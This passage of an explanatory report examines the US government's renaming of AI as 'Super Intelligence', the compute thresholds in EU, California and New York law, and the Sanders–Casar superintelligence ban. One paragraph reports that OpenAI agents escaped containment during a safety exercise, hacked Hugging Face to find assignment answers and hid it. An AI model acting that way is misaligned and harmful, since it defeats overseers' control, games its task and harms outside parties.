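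- If elections drive it, activity should rise before a vote and differ by party. September 2026 fits again, and NOTUS's *I tried to document how every member of Congress feels about AI* classed nearly 60 percent of Democrats as critical of AI and nearly 70 percent of Republicans as positive. But members of the House of Lords never face voters, and they held the debate on a moratorium.

These causes can also work together. Coxon's warning might have faded in a week if no election had been near, and ControlAI would have struggled more to book meetings before ChatGPT. The label may even be a result of concern, with lawmakers who are already alarmed choosing the most dramatic word available.

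A campaign group could test the word's effect in its own emails to lawmakers. It could write to 1,400 of them, roughly the number of parliamentarians implied by lgonza's figures, and randomly use "superintelligence" in half the emails and "very advanced AI" in the rest. Based on ControlAI's 160 or so meetings, about 11 percent might agree to talk. The experiment could reliably detect a difference of about 5 percentage points, such as 11 percent against 16. It would cost almost nothing extra, but the group would have to use a term it might think was worse in half its emails.

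## How legal definitions limit what a label can do

If a law regulating superintelligence defines the term, the definition matters more than the word. American courts apply a statute's own definition of a term even when it differs from the ordinary meaning. In 2018 the Supreme Court ruled unanimously against Paul Somers, whom Digital Realty Trust had fired after he complained to senior managers about suspected breaches of securities law. Most people would call him a whistleblower, but the Dodd-Frank Act, the law he relied on, defined a whistleblower as someone who reports to the Securities and Exchange Commission, and he hadn't done that.

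Ordinary meaning matters mainly when a statute leaves a term undefined. In 1893 the US Supreme Court had to decide whether tomatoes were vegetables, because a tariff law taxed imported vegetables but let fruit in free. Botanists classify the tomato as a fruit, but the justices ruled that it was a vegetable because people call it one when they talk about food served at dinner. The importers therefore did not recover the duties they had paid.

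A court would find it harder to apply a law that banned "superintelligence" without defining it, because the word is a "nebulous term," as Gizmodo's *Bernie Sanders Calls for Global Ban on AI Superintelligence* calls it. American judges usually give a word the meaning it had when the legislature passed the law. The government's new usage should therefore have little effect on older statutes, but a lawyer could cite it as evidence of what an undefined word meant in a statute passed in 2027.

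### Rules based on computing power

The main laws on advanced AI avoid this difficulty because their duties don't depend on the word "superintelligence." The European Union's AI Act places its heaviest duties for models on "general-purpose AI models with systemic risk." The European Commission (2025), which enforces these rules, describes systemic risks as specific to the most advanced general-purpose models and able to have a significant impact on the EU market. Under the law, as the European Commission's *Article 51* page reproduces it, a model can enter this category in two ways:

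- It has "high impact capabilities." The law presumes this if training took more than 10²⁵ floating-point operations (FLOP), the basic calculations, such as additions and multiplications, that a computer performs.
- The Commission decides that its capabilities or impact are equivalent, either on its own initiative or after an alert from a panel of scientists.

The European Commission's *General FAQ* defines high-impact capabilities as those that match or exceed the capabilities of the most advanced models. The comparison is with other models, so nobody has to decide how a machine compares with a person. A company must notify the Commission within two weeks of a model reaching the computing-power threshold, or of learning that it will. The company can then argue that the model is less capable than its computing power suggests. If the Commission agrees, the company no longer has the extra duties,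 which include testing the model for dangerous behavior and reporting serious incidents.

The EU amended the AI Act in 2026 (European Parliament, *AI Act*, 2025, latest update), but the consolidated text of July 27 still contained the 10²⁵ figure. The Commission must change that figure when better algorithms or hardware make it outdated. Since August 2, the Commission has also been able to evaluate models, restrict their sale and fine companies up to 3 percent of worldwide turnover or €15 million (Stan, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*, 2026).

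California's SB 53, which Governor Newsom signed in September 2025, uses the term "frontier model." According to Orrick's *California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025), such a model must learn from a broad set of data, produce general output and adapt to many tasks. Its training, including any later fine-tuning, must also take more than 10²⁶ operations, ten times the European figure. Davis Wright Tremaine's *California Enacts AI Frontier Model Disclosure Law* (2025) explains that developers with annual revenue above $500 million must disclose how they govern their AI.

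The California Legislature acknowledged in the findings of *California SB 53* (2025) that the law would leave gaps, since models from smaller companies, or models behind the frontier, may one day pose significant catastrophic risk and require another law.

New York's RAISE Act shows that a definition can change while the label stays the same. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the act in December 2025 and an amended version on March 27, 2026, and it takes effect on January 1, 2027, according to Wiley's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*. Like California's law, it applies to "frontier models" above 10²⁶ operations, and Davis Polk calls the two thresholds identical. The original version also covered distilled models, which are smaller models that developers train to imitate larger ones, but MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)*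 found that the final version leaves them out.

According to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act*, the amendment also gave New York the same $500 million revenue test as California and cut the maximum penalty for a first violation from $10 million to $1 million. These changes helped companies that make distilled models far more than a friendlier name for the models could have.

Some members of Congress have adopted the states' vocabulary. A draft federal law defines "frontier model" and "catastrophic risk", according to the *Section-by-Section Summary Great American Artificial Intelligence Act (Discussion Draft)* from Rep. Trahan's office.

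### A model between two thresholds

Before training a model, a developer can estimate how much computation the training will need. The estimate depends on the number of parameters (the values that training adjusts) and the number of tokens (the pieces of text the model learns from). An ordinary language model needs about six operations per parameter for each token, about two to make a prediction and four to work out how to improve it.

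Suppose a company plans a model with 400 billion parameters and 40 trillion tokens:

training computation ≈ 6 × (4 × 10¹¹) × (4 × 10¹³) = 9.6 × 10²⁵ FLOP

This amount of training compute is almost ten times the European threshold but 4 percent below the American ones. The company would have to notify the Commission, and the EU would treat the model as one with systemic risk unless the company could show that it was less capable than expected. Under California and New York law, the same model would not be a frontier model.

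Only another 4 × 10²⁴ operations, or about 1.7 trillion more tokens at the same rate, would bring the model's total to the 10²⁶ threshold. Both states count later training, so a company could push the model past the threshold months after finishing the first version, perhaps without making it noticeably better.

According to the FAQ, a company that modifies someone else's model takes on a provider's obligations under the EU rules only if it uses more than a third of the original training computation. For this model, that cutoff would be 3.2 × 10²⁵ FLOP, more than three times the systemic-risk threshold. Almost everyone who adapted the model would use less computation than the cutoff.

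Computing power is a crude measure of what a model can do. A failed training run uses as many operations as a successful one, and a developer with better methods can get the same ability from fewer operations. But the sum above is the same whether the company advertises the model as a superintelligence or a writing aid.

### A definition with few consequences

Senators Hawley and Blumenthal did define superintelligence in their *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025*. Their bill uses the term "artificial superintelligence" for AI that has all of the following characteristics, or that someone could easily modify to have them:

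- It can work autonomously and effectively for long periods in open-ended environments, in pursuit of broad objectives.
- It can match or exceed human cognitive performance "across most domains or tasks."
- It could potentially change or improve its own functions in ways that "could plausibly circumvent human control or oversight."

The second condition is much easier to meet than Bostrom's definition, because a system would only have to equal people in most fields. The other two, autonomy and self-modification, make the bill's definition narrower, because Bostrom's requires neither. A machine that only answered questions, however brilliantly, could meet his definition but not the bill's.

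These differences would have little immediate effect, because the bill's binding duties don't depend on the definition. They apply to developers of "advanced artificial intelligence systems," meaning those that took more than 10²⁶ operations to train. The model in the example would narrowly miss this threshold. Developers of systems above it would have to join a testing program at the Department of Energy and hand over code, training data and other details on request. A developer that released a system without complying would face a fine of at least $1 million a day.

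"Artificial superintelligence" comes up only in the department's research and planning. Officials would help Congress judge whether AI systems could reach it, and would draft options for preventing or managing it, including nationalization. If Congress deleted the term and its definition, the department would have one less subject to study, but companies' obligations would not change.

A researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) liked this part of the bill. Writing for MIRI's Technical Governance Team in *The Hawley-Blumenthal AI Risk Evaluation Act* (2025), the researcher praised the senators for taking superintelligence seriously, but regretted that companies would not have to disclose anything before training a system or using it internally. The bill does count a company as a developer once it takes "steps to initiate a training run," so officials might be able to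 ask for information early. But they would first have to know about the run, and the bill doesn't clearly require the company to tell them.

### The ban that Sanders and Casar proposed

The definition matters much more in the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, because the bill would make it a crime to build anything that meets it. Senator Sanders and Representative Casar changed the definition between announcing the bill and introducing it. Their September 3 summary, *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, defined superintelligence as AI that could "match or exceed" human performance across "a broad range of domains or tasks," or that someone could easily modify to do so. The bill they introduced on September 23 required a system to beat human performance in most domains or tasks, according to *Sanders superintelligence ban would pause AI and jail violators* (Stan, 2026).

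The bill's title stayed the same, but if Stan's account follows the bill's wording closely, this was a substantial change. The strongest models of late 2026 arguably already match people across a broad range of tasks, so the September 3 wording could have banned products on sale. The later wording gives their makers a better argument that the ban doesn't cover those products, though that argument is far from certain to succeed.

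Both versions also contain a second definition, under which a system would count as superintelligent if it could plan and carry out the disempowerment of humanity, regardless of its general ability. The first summary included "overthrowing or undermining the U.S. government," and the September 23 version, as Stan describes it, added the destruction of humanity. A narrow system that could design and release a sufficiently deadly virus might qualify.

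Casar also drew attention to "superintelligence precursor characteristics." Roll Call reported that the bill would ban systems that display these characteristics, which include the capacity to deceive humans, modify the system's own functions or help someone design nuclear, chemical or biological weapons. Stan describes self-modification only as a warning sign, which sounds less strict than a ban.

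The difference matters because some existing systems have behaved this way. Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* (2026) notes that Sanders's announcement mentioned an attack on the AI company Hugging Face. More than a thousand OpenAI agents escaped containment during a safety exercise, hacked Hugging Face to find answers to their assignment and tried to hide what they were doing. If the ability to deceive people were enough to trigger a ban, the bill could prohibit systems that hardly anyone considers superintelligent. Its reach would depend largely on how well or how often a system had to deceive people.

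The British bill that Alex Sobel introduced takes a similar approach. ControlAI's *UK ASI Draft Bill* would prohibit superintelligent AI and "monitor and restrict the precursors" to it.

Sanders and Casar's bill would first apply through a numerical threshold, immediately pausing work on systems that take 10²⁵ or more operations to train. The pause would last until a new Department of Artificial Intelligence was fully staffed and had written clear rules. After that, a company would need a charter from the department to build or sell such systems, and would have to submit plans before development and get final approval before public release.

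The model in the example would therefore have to wait, whether or not it was close to superintelligent. Casar pointed out that the bill would not pause all AI, and a spam filter takes far too little computation to be affected. But the pause is the part of the bill that would immediately change frontier companies' plans, even though the title mentions only superintelligence.

Individuals could get up to 20 years in prison, a penalty Sanders and Casar compare to existing ones for unlawfully developing nuclear weapons. Companies would face what the two lawmakers call the "corporate death penalty," and the new department would supervise the destruction of any superintelligence already built.

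Several employees of AI companies endorsed the bill anyway, according to *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* (Cappelletti, 2026). One of them, OpenAI safety researcher Juan Felipe Cerón Uribe, said that superintelligence could go extremely right or extremely wrong and that "we shouldn't be playing such games."

Brendan Steinhauser, chief executive of the advocacy group Alliance for Secure AI, told Roll Call that the two lawmakers deserved credit for "taking superintelligence seriously" but that "a more measured approach is necessary." Three weeks earlier he had called for an enforceable deal between Trump and China's president, Xi Jinping. Casar acknowledged that others, including people in the technology industry, objected to a mandatory American pause without an international agreement, although the bill does direct the government to seek one. Steinhauser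 and the sponsors use the same word for the danger but disagree about what the law should do.

Cappelletti considered the bill unlikely to pass in a Republican Congress. Bills that have not passed expire when the new Congress meets in January, so Sanders and Casar will have to reintroduce theirs and could change the definition a second time.

### Applying the definitions before a system exists

A ban on developing something has to apply before the thing exists, and the computing thresholds are the easiest to apply that early. A company needs to know roughly how many parameters and tokens it plans to use before it reserves thousands of chips for several months, and an official with those figures can multiply them to estimate how much computation the training will take.

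The phrase "most domains or tasks" is much harder to apply before a system is trained. Even after settling which domains count and which people to compare the system with, the official would have only a forecast of its abilities, because there would be nothing to test yet. Developers can predict fairly well how accurately a planned model will predict text, but they are much worse at predicting when it will acquire a particular skill.

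The phrase "can easily be modified to exhibit," which appears in the senators' bill and in Sanders and Casar's first summary, is also hard to apply. Someone has to try the modifications, and how easy they are depends on what engineers know at the time. A new technique could make a lawful model prohibited a year after its release, even if no one had changed it.

Nobody can fully test whether a system can destroy humanity, so officials would have to test smaller abilities in a closed environment, such as breaking into computers, planning a biological attack or evading monitoring. This is the best argument for regulating precursor characteristics, since officials can look for them in weaker models and stop development before anyone builds a stronger one. They would still need to set a passing score for each test.

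The prison sentences make precision more important. American courts can strike down a criminal law that is too vague for people to know what it forbids, and an engineer facing 20 years in prison would certainly make that argument. An engineer can tell whether a system crosses the 10²⁵ threshold, but not whether it falls under a ban on systems that beat people in most domains. The new department could fix this by publishing the domains and the tests in its rules.

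Sanders and Casar's summary provides penalties for anyone who attempts to violate the ban, so a company's choice of label could matter as evidence of intent. To prove an attempt, a prosecutor would normally have to show what the company meant to build, and could cite the fact that it called its laboratory a superintelligence laboratory. The company could reply that it used the word in another sense, as Microsoft did for its medical system. The name could not prove that a finished system met the legal definition.

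### Three readings of a ban

If Congress passed a law that said only "No one may develop superintelligence," its effect would depend on which definition a court used. The table compares Bostrom's 2014 definition, the Sanders and Casar bill as Stan describes it, and President Trump's executive order, which gives "Super Intelligence" the existing statutory meaning of AI.

| System | Bostrom | Sanders and Casar | Executive order |
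|---|---|---|---|
| Spam filter | Allowed | Allowed | Banned |
| Chess engine | Allowed | Allowed | Banned |
| AI slightly better than people in 60 percent of fields | Allowed | Banned | Banned |
| Narrow AI able to plan and carry out human extinction | Allowed | Banned | Banned |
| AI far better than people in virtually every field | Banned | Banned | Banned |
| Cultured brain tissue far better than people in virtually every field | Banned | Probably allowed | Probably allowed |

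The three definitions agree on only one row of the table. A ban that used the order's definition would cover better spam filters, while one that used Bostrom's would allow a company to build a system capable of causing human extinction, as long as it was bad at enough other things. The bill's definition works better as a prohibition than the other two, which Bostrom and the White House did not write for that purpose.

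The Sanders and Casar bill would not ban a spam filter just because agencies called it SI, no matter how often they did so. A court would apply the bill's own definition and ask whether the filter beats people in most domains or could bring down humanity. The definitions in Hawley and Blumenthal's bill begin with "In this Act," a common formula that confines them to that law, and the executive order defines SI only for its own purposes.

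The same rule prevents a company from escaping a ban by selling a machine that meets the definition under a modest name, such as "autocomplete."

Courts probably wouldn't imprison makers of spam filters even under the one-sentence law. They try to avoid absurd results when a statute's wording allows another reading, and "superintelligence" had an established meaning long before 2026. Systems like the one in the third row would be harder cases, because Bostrom's definition and the bill's give different answers and neither is absurd.

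The bill would name the new agency the Department of Artificial Intelligence, even though under the executive order officials are not supposed to acknowledge the term "artificial intelligence."

### Contracts, standards and state law

The new name could cause more trouble outside federal statutes. Wiley Rein's lawyers warned that the government's language could begin to diverge from industry standards, state laws and companies' own governance and compliance programs. People who write documents other than statutes often have less reason than a legislature to define every term.

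Suppose an agency's contract requires a supplier to disclose any "SI" in its product. If the contract repeats the order's definition, the supplier has to disclose its spam filter. If it leaves the term undefined, the supplier might reasonably take "SI" to mean something much more advanced and disclose nothing. A court would then have to decide what the two sides meant, perhaps from their emails and from how others in the industry use the term.

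The opposite mistake is also possible. A donor who had read Bostrom might give a university money on the condition that it did no work on superintelligence. The university could then win a federal award for weather-prediction research described as "Super Intelligence" and have to explain the difference to the donor. Defining the term in either agreement would prevent the dispute, and one sentence would be enough.

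Many of the companies that help NIST write its standards also follow international standards written for "artificial intelligence." If the government replaces "AI" with "SI" but keeps the same meaning, a note saying so is enough. If Congress later gave SI a narrower definition, companies could no longer assume that federal guidance on SI and an international standard on AI applied to the same software. Using the narrower term in existing statutes could also reduce what those statutes cover. For example, a research program that now covers every kind of AI might lose its authority to fund useful but less capable systems.

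The California and New York laws on frontier models are fairly well protected from such changes because they set their own numerical thresholds. A state law that borrows its definition from the U.S. Code is more exposed. If Congress rewrote the federal definition of AI, a court might have to decide whether the state law kept the old wording or adopted the new one, and states have different rules about that.

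A compliance department that searches new federal documents for "artificial intelligence" could miss a notice that uses only the term "SI," even if the notice applies to software the company has used for years.

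## The arguments over renaming AI

Most of the dispute over "Super Intelligence" concerns its effects outside statutes and courtrooms. People disagree about whether the name fits, why President Trump wanted it and how the public will react to it. Some of these views are compatible. For instance, Trump could have chosen the name to sell the technology, and it could still put people off.

### Is the new name more accurate?

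The White House, quoted by Giella, says that "Super Intelligence" "more appropriately captures" the technology's promise and growing capabilities. Trump also said after the September summit that "artificial" made the technology sound like a hoax, as Lawler (2026) reported in *Trump and CEOs try to shed AI's toxic branding*.

Jensen Huang of Nvidia has been the industry's most enthusiastic adopter of the new name. When he said "AI" by mistake at the White House, he corrected himself and added, "I am going to get good at this." Free Press Journal's *Elon Musk, Jensen Huang & Other Trump Allies Adopt 'Super Intelligence'* describes a post on X in which he presented superintelligence as a big opportunity for discovery, productivity and health. Those benefits are a reason to want the technology, but they don't show that the name is accurate.

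A better argument is that the name describes where the field is going. Guy Zidkia, who runs the company mylo AI, told Giella that the term "acknowledges the direction" of a revolution already underway. The old name was aspirational too. No machine of 1955 was intelligent in the sense John McCarthy hoped for when he coined "artificial intelligence," and *Strategic Polysemy in AI Discourse* (LaCroix, Mallory and Luccioni, 2026) says he chose the phrase to attract attention and secure funding. Anyone who accepted that name for decades of clumsy programs can't easily object to the new one just because it is aspirational.

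But Trump says the new name is more accurate, not more hopeful, and the government applies it to all AI software now in use, including programs such as spam filters that are not on track to outthink humans.

Trump's complaint about "artificial" also depends on how people understand the word. It can mean fake, as in an artificial smile, or made by people, as in artificial light. AI researchers use it in the second sense. Litt (2026), in *Why Trump’s Rebrand of Artificial Intelligence to Super Intelligent Matters*, thinks the shared language of AI already puts too much emphasis on intelligence and "far too little on artifice." On that view, Trump is removing the more useful half of the name. People made every system the order covers, so "artificial" is accurate for all of them, while "super" is accurate for very few.

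The public seems to prefer the old name. In a YouGov poll that Lawler cites, 53 percent of respondents thought "artificial intelligence" was the better term and 9 percent preferred "super intelligence." Some of that preference is probably habit or dislike of the president, so the poll is weak evidence about which term is more accurate.

A researcher could test accuracy by telling some people that a program is "AI" and others that it is "Super Intelligence," then asking both groups what it can do. The more accurate name is the one that leads to better guesses. "Super Intelligence" might do better for the strongest models, because people whose idea of AI comes from an early chatbot probably underestimate them. It would almost certainly do worse for most of the other software the order covers.

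### The name as an advertisement

Several critics think the renaming was meant to divert attention rather than describe AI accurately. Lance Ulanoff, in TechRadar's *Trump wants to rename Artificial Intelligence ‘Super Intelligence’*, called it misdirection by a president whose real message was that he didn't want to regulate the technology. The A.V. Club's *What's behind Hollywood's—and Trump's—obsession with making AI "super"* describes the name as a way to distract people from AI's "very human problems."

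There is good evidence that promotion was part of the motive. Lawler reported that leaders in Washington and Silicon Valley feared a public backlash would hold the technology back, and described the label as part of an effort to change the story. Huang has started calling data centers "super intelligence factories" while local opposition to them is hurting some congressional candidates. Jean-Pierre Dubé, a marketing professor at the University of Chicago, told the news agency AFP he also sees real concern at the White House that the backlash could slow economic growth and give China the lead (*AI rebrand unlikely to win over sceptical public, experts warn*, eNCA, 2026).

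The name is less closely tied to the refusal to regulate, because the refusal came first. According to Slashdot's *Trump Denounces Attempts to Control AI, Wants It Renamed 'Super Intelligence'* (2026), even in the UN speech that introduced "super intelligence," Trump used the old name when he rejected global control of "the artificial intelligence being spoken of so much now."

Misdirection also works only if people stop paying attention to the policy, but Ulanoff put Trump's opposition to regulation in his headline. The renaming may even have given reporters another opportunity to write about that opposition.

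In Talking Points Memo's *Trump’s Move to Rename Artificial Intelligence to ‘Super Intelligence’*, Jason Blazakis argues more broadly that the change "isn't just about nomenclature" because Trump has entered a debate about where AI will lead. Optimists such as the investor Marc Andreessen expect more powerful AI to bring abundance, while Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares think superintelligence would probably cause human extinction. If Blazakis is right about these associations, the word is a risky choice for advertising AI because it reminds some of the audience of the extinction risk.

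The promotion argument would be stronger if officials cited the technology's "super" qualities as a reason to reject particular rules, or if agencies wrote more favorably about the same software after changing its name. It would be weaker if the administration kept the name and accepted binding regulation. The accord with six companies doesn't help either side much, because a government that wants to look careful without regulating would be likely to choose a voluntary agreement.

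### Will "super" frighten people?

Dubé agrees with the critics about the motive but expects the campaign to fail. He told AFP that if "artificial" already encourages fear, "super" seems "far more worrisome," and he called it a poor choice of brand. Ronald Kline, a historian at Cornell University, told AFP that the phrase "means going beyond human intelligence." Harry Enten of CNN made much the same prediction as Dubé, based on polls about machines smarter than people.

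Trump's promotion of the name may also be a problem, because public trust in a brand usually depends partly on who is behind it, and he has little public trust on AI. In a Quinnipiac University poll that AFP cites, 25 percent of voters were satisfied with his approach to AI and 58 percent were dissatisfied.

Dubé's argument is conditional, however, and its premise that the word "artificial" frightens people is not obviously true. They may instead be afraid of the job losses and accidents they read about. "Super" is also cheerful in most everyday uses. Trump may have that meaning in mind, while Kline hears the one Bostrom's readers know.

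Lawler expects AI to seem about as scary under another name. People who oppose a data center because of its electricity use would have the same objection if it were called a super intelligence factory. Younger workers who worry about their careers won't feel much better or worse because an agency has changed its website. This fits reasonably well with the experiments on wording, in which the effects were mostly small when people had other information.

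Trump's argument has a similar weakness. He wants a name that doesn't sound like a hoax, but Lawler points out that most Americans already believe AI is real, which is why they are worried.

An experiment that changed only the name would support Dubé if "Super Intelligence" made people more worried. The result would matter for regulation if the name also made them want stricter rules. Supporters of strict regulation have a reason to hope for that result, since the president's use of the name would then increase public support for such rules.

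### A formality for dealing with Washington

An industry lobbyist told AFP that companies would use the new term "when it has to be used," meaning when they communicate with the administration. The lobbyist said that insisting on "AI" wasn't "a fight you need to pick." Some company representatives told Lawler that they planned to say "SI" to the president and in their work with the federal government. Others didn't expect the term to spread much further.

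The order supports this view, because it binds only federal agencies. In *President Donald Trump says anyone using the term ‘artificial intelligence’ is ‘the enemy’*, Stanciuc (2026) added that courts limit how hard the president can press companies and journalists to follow it.

Siegler (2026), in *SIgh*, sees the same behavior as a test of loyalty to Trump. He thinks executives have little choice but to comply, because a president who feels insulted can hurt their companies and shareholders. Siegler and the lobbyist seem to agree that executives don't much care which word they use, but Siegler is more troubled by why they use it.

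Siegler's worry about companies deferring to the White House is reasonable, but their use of "SI" is weak evidence for it. A company gives up almost nothing by saying "SI", so an executive who would refuse a serious demand might still use the term to avoid a pointless quarrel. A company softening a safety report to please the White House would be much better evidence.

Sammons (2026), in *No, It's Not "Super Intelligence"*, an article in the Catholic magazine *Crisis*, considers most of Trump's renamings relatively harmless but thinks this one could have wide and harmful consequences. Unlike "Gulf of America", which doesn't mislead sailors about the water, "Super Intelligence" could mislead a hospital manager about what a piece of software can do.

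The lobbyist's prediction is easy to check by comparing what companies say to different audiences. Nvidia vice president Ian Buck used "superintelligence" and related words about five times in a keynote at the company's developer conference in Washington, according to InternetUA's *Nvidia називає ШІ «суперінтелектом» на вимогу Білого дому* (2026), which relays a Business Insider report. The lobbyist would expect to hear those words in Washington. If Nvidia goes back to "AI" at conferences elsewhere, the term is probably a courtesy to the administration.

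Internal documents would be an even better test, because the president is unlikely to read them. If engineers at AI companies started writing "SI" to each other, the lobbyist's explanation would no longer be enough. One of Lawler's sources compared the change to "Gulf of America," which many oil executives adopted in both internal and public communications.

The formality view would also be wrong if the name acquired legal consequences of its own, for example through a new statutory definition.

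### Losing a word for the most dangerous systems

People who want to stop superintelligence object more specifically that the word already has a meaning. David Krueger, an AI professor who founded the advocacy nonprofit Evitable, told the SF Standard that it refers to AI so vastly superhuman that it would be very difficult, if not impossible, to control. Free Press Journal repeats this remark. Tech Times UK's *Trump's 'Super Intelligence' Rebrand Creates A Bigger AI Problem* (2026) raised the same objection the day after Trump's UN speech.

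The worry is that if "superintelligence" comes to mean all AI, campaigners will have no familiar word for the systems they most want to prohibit. A demand for a ban depends on voters understanding roughly what it would cover. A voter who learned the term from a federal website and then heard Senator Sanders call for a ban on superintelligence could reasonably conclude that Sanders wants to take away the chatbot they use at work. An opponent could encourage that mistake without lying, because the government's definition does include the chatbot.

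This is a good argument about what could happen, but the effect hasn't yet appeared on any visible scale. Since the order, Sanders, OpenAI and Meta's Alexandr Wang have all used the word in roughly its older sense, and listeners seem to have understood them.

The word "superintelligence" would become less useful to campaigners for a ban if more people came to think the ban would prohibit products already on sale. A pollster could measure this directly by asking people every few months what a ban on superintelligence would prohibit. If the campaigners' allies in Congress started leaving the word out of bill titles, that would also show it was becoming less useful.

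Some people concerned about AI have proposed a narrower term, such as "overwhelming superintelligence," mainly because they worry that companies and enthusiasts call a system superintelligent when it is only very good at a few tasks. The term means AI far more capable than humanity as a whole, whereas a weaker kind of superintelligence might only be smarter than any single person. The phrase is deliberately clumsy, so marketers are unlikely to adopt it. A short, attractive word changes meaning as people find new uses for it, and defending the original meaning takes constant effort.

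One objection to renaming is that it gives up a well-established word too quickly. Another is that an AI's ability to overwhelm people depends on their defenses as well as its intelligence, so a moderately capable system might take over a badly protected world while a much stronger one might fail against good safeguards. "Takeover-capable AI" avoids this problem by naming the danger. The term resembles the part of Sanders and Casar's bill about disempowering humanity.

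A clumsy term is a small problem in a statute, which can define whatever term it uses, but a much larger one in a political campaign, because few candidates want a ten-syllable phrase on a sign. "Overwhelming superintelligence" also contains the disputed word. If people come to think that superintelligence means chatbots, they may take the longer phrase to mean a very good chatbot. "Takeover-capable AI" avoids that word and so looks like the better choice, although it assumes that the listener already believes a takeover is possible.

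### Were the words misleading all along?

LaCroix and colleagues published their criticism of AI's vocabulary before Trump's order, and it applies to much more than "superintelligence." They write about polysemy, where one word has several related meanings. Polysemy is usually harmless, but it becomes what they call strategic polysemy when speakers benefit from a word's everyday meaning and can still fall back on a narrower technical one.

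LaCroix and colleagues give "hallucination" as one example of what they call "glosslighting," from "glossary" and "gaslight." In everyday use, the word describes a mind perceiving something that isn't there. Engineers use it for false output from a system that, LaCroix and colleagues argue, doesn't perceive anything. A company can let the public imagine a mind and then fall back on the technical meaning when someone objects. Glosslighting doesn't require an intention to deceive, because LaCroix and colleagues hold speakers responsible for misunderstandings that anyone could have foreseen.

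LaCroix and colleagues think that describing AI with words like "agent" and "reason" prepares people to believe stories about superintelligence. In their view, someone who has read such descriptions for years will find it easier to imagine a machine that turns against humanity. They think the hopeful and frightening versions of these stories both serve to generate hype "for the accumulation of capital."

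That last claim fits companies better than it fits Yudkowsky and Soares, who want governments to shut down the development of superintelligence. Bostrom's use of "superintelligence" isn't a good example of glosslighting either, because his technical definition is at least as dramatic as anything the public imagines and gives him no modest meaning to fall back on.

The government's use of "Super Intelligence" fits the pattern much better. People who hear the name may imagine a machine that surpasses them, but an official who has to justify the name can point to a legal definition broad enough to include spam filters.

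LaCroix and colleagues support their account mainly with examples, such as headlines and companies' descriptions of their products. Testing whether the words change beliefs requires experiments, and the most thorough one, by Hou and colleagues, found that humanlike language had little or no effect. LaCroix and colleagues also cite research in which people who knew less about AI were more receptive to it. This gives companies a motive to keep the technology mysterious, but it concerns what people know about AI rather than the words used to describe it. An experiment would support their account better if it found that readers of plainly worded material understood a system better and made different choices about regulating it.

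Proponents of renaming AI favor plain technical language, an idea they take from the computer scientist Drew McDermott. In the 1970s, McDermott complained about programmers who gave part of a program a name like UNDERSTAND and then believed that it understood. He suggested calling it something like G0034 and seeing whether anyone was still convinced. Regulators have already done something similar by defining frontier models partly by the number of operations used in training. It is less clear how voters could debate AI policy in such technical terms.

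The neuroscientist Joseph Keller, then a visiting fellow at the Brookings Institution, made a similar complaint about lawmakers. *Beyond the Buzz* (Keller, 2024) argued that companies were supplying much of the language of AI policy and that politicians with little time for research repeated it. Keller pointed out that industry leaders had made AGI a business milestone, although it was unclear how anyone would know they had reached it. He feared unsuitable laws and new institutions with "ill-defined missions," and wanted developers to back their claims with adequate tests.

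Keller mentions speeches by Rishi Sunak and President Biden but no law that went wrong because of a word. His case would be much stronger if a legislature created an agency to supervise "superintelligence" and the agency couldn't work out which systems to inspect.

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor have deeper doubts about using superintelligence as a guide to policy. Their 2025 essay *AI as Normal Technology* argues that people should worry less about how intelligent a system is and more about how much power it has to change the world, which depends on what people connect it to and allow it to do. They therefore prefer policies that make society more resilient, rather than drastic measures based on forecasts of superintelligence. If they are right, neither Trump's name nor the campaigners' is a good basis for regulation. A system that gained a great deal of power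 through its abilities alone, despite people's efforts to restrict it, would be strong evidence against their view.

In 1956 Allen Newell and Herbert Simon, two founders of artificial intelligence, preferred a duller name for the field, "complex information processing." Language Log's *"Basically pleasant bureaucrat" vs. "Sexy murder poet"* (2026) quotes the statistician Cosma Shalizi, who thinks that name would have left us with "many fewer myths to contend with."

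Simon's career is a reason to doubt that a sober name restrains researchers, since he made his overconfident prediction about computer chess a year after choosing one for the field. Such a name might still have kept newspapers from repeating the forecast.

By 1969 Simon had given up on replacing "artificial intelligence." In a line that AFP quotes, he wrote that "it may prove easier to cleanse the phrase than to dispense with it." So far, no other term has replaced it, but the phrase has been only partly cleansed. Most people now say "AI" without thinking about the words it stands for, while the president still associates "artificial" with "fake."

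The same could happen to "Super Intelligence". If people used "SI" for long enough, the letters might come to mean ordinary software, and the name would no longer impress or frighten anyone. That would resolve most of the complaints about accuracy, promotion and backfire. It would also complete the loss that Krueger's side worries about, because a term that no longer suggests anything beyond human ability is no use for warning people about it.
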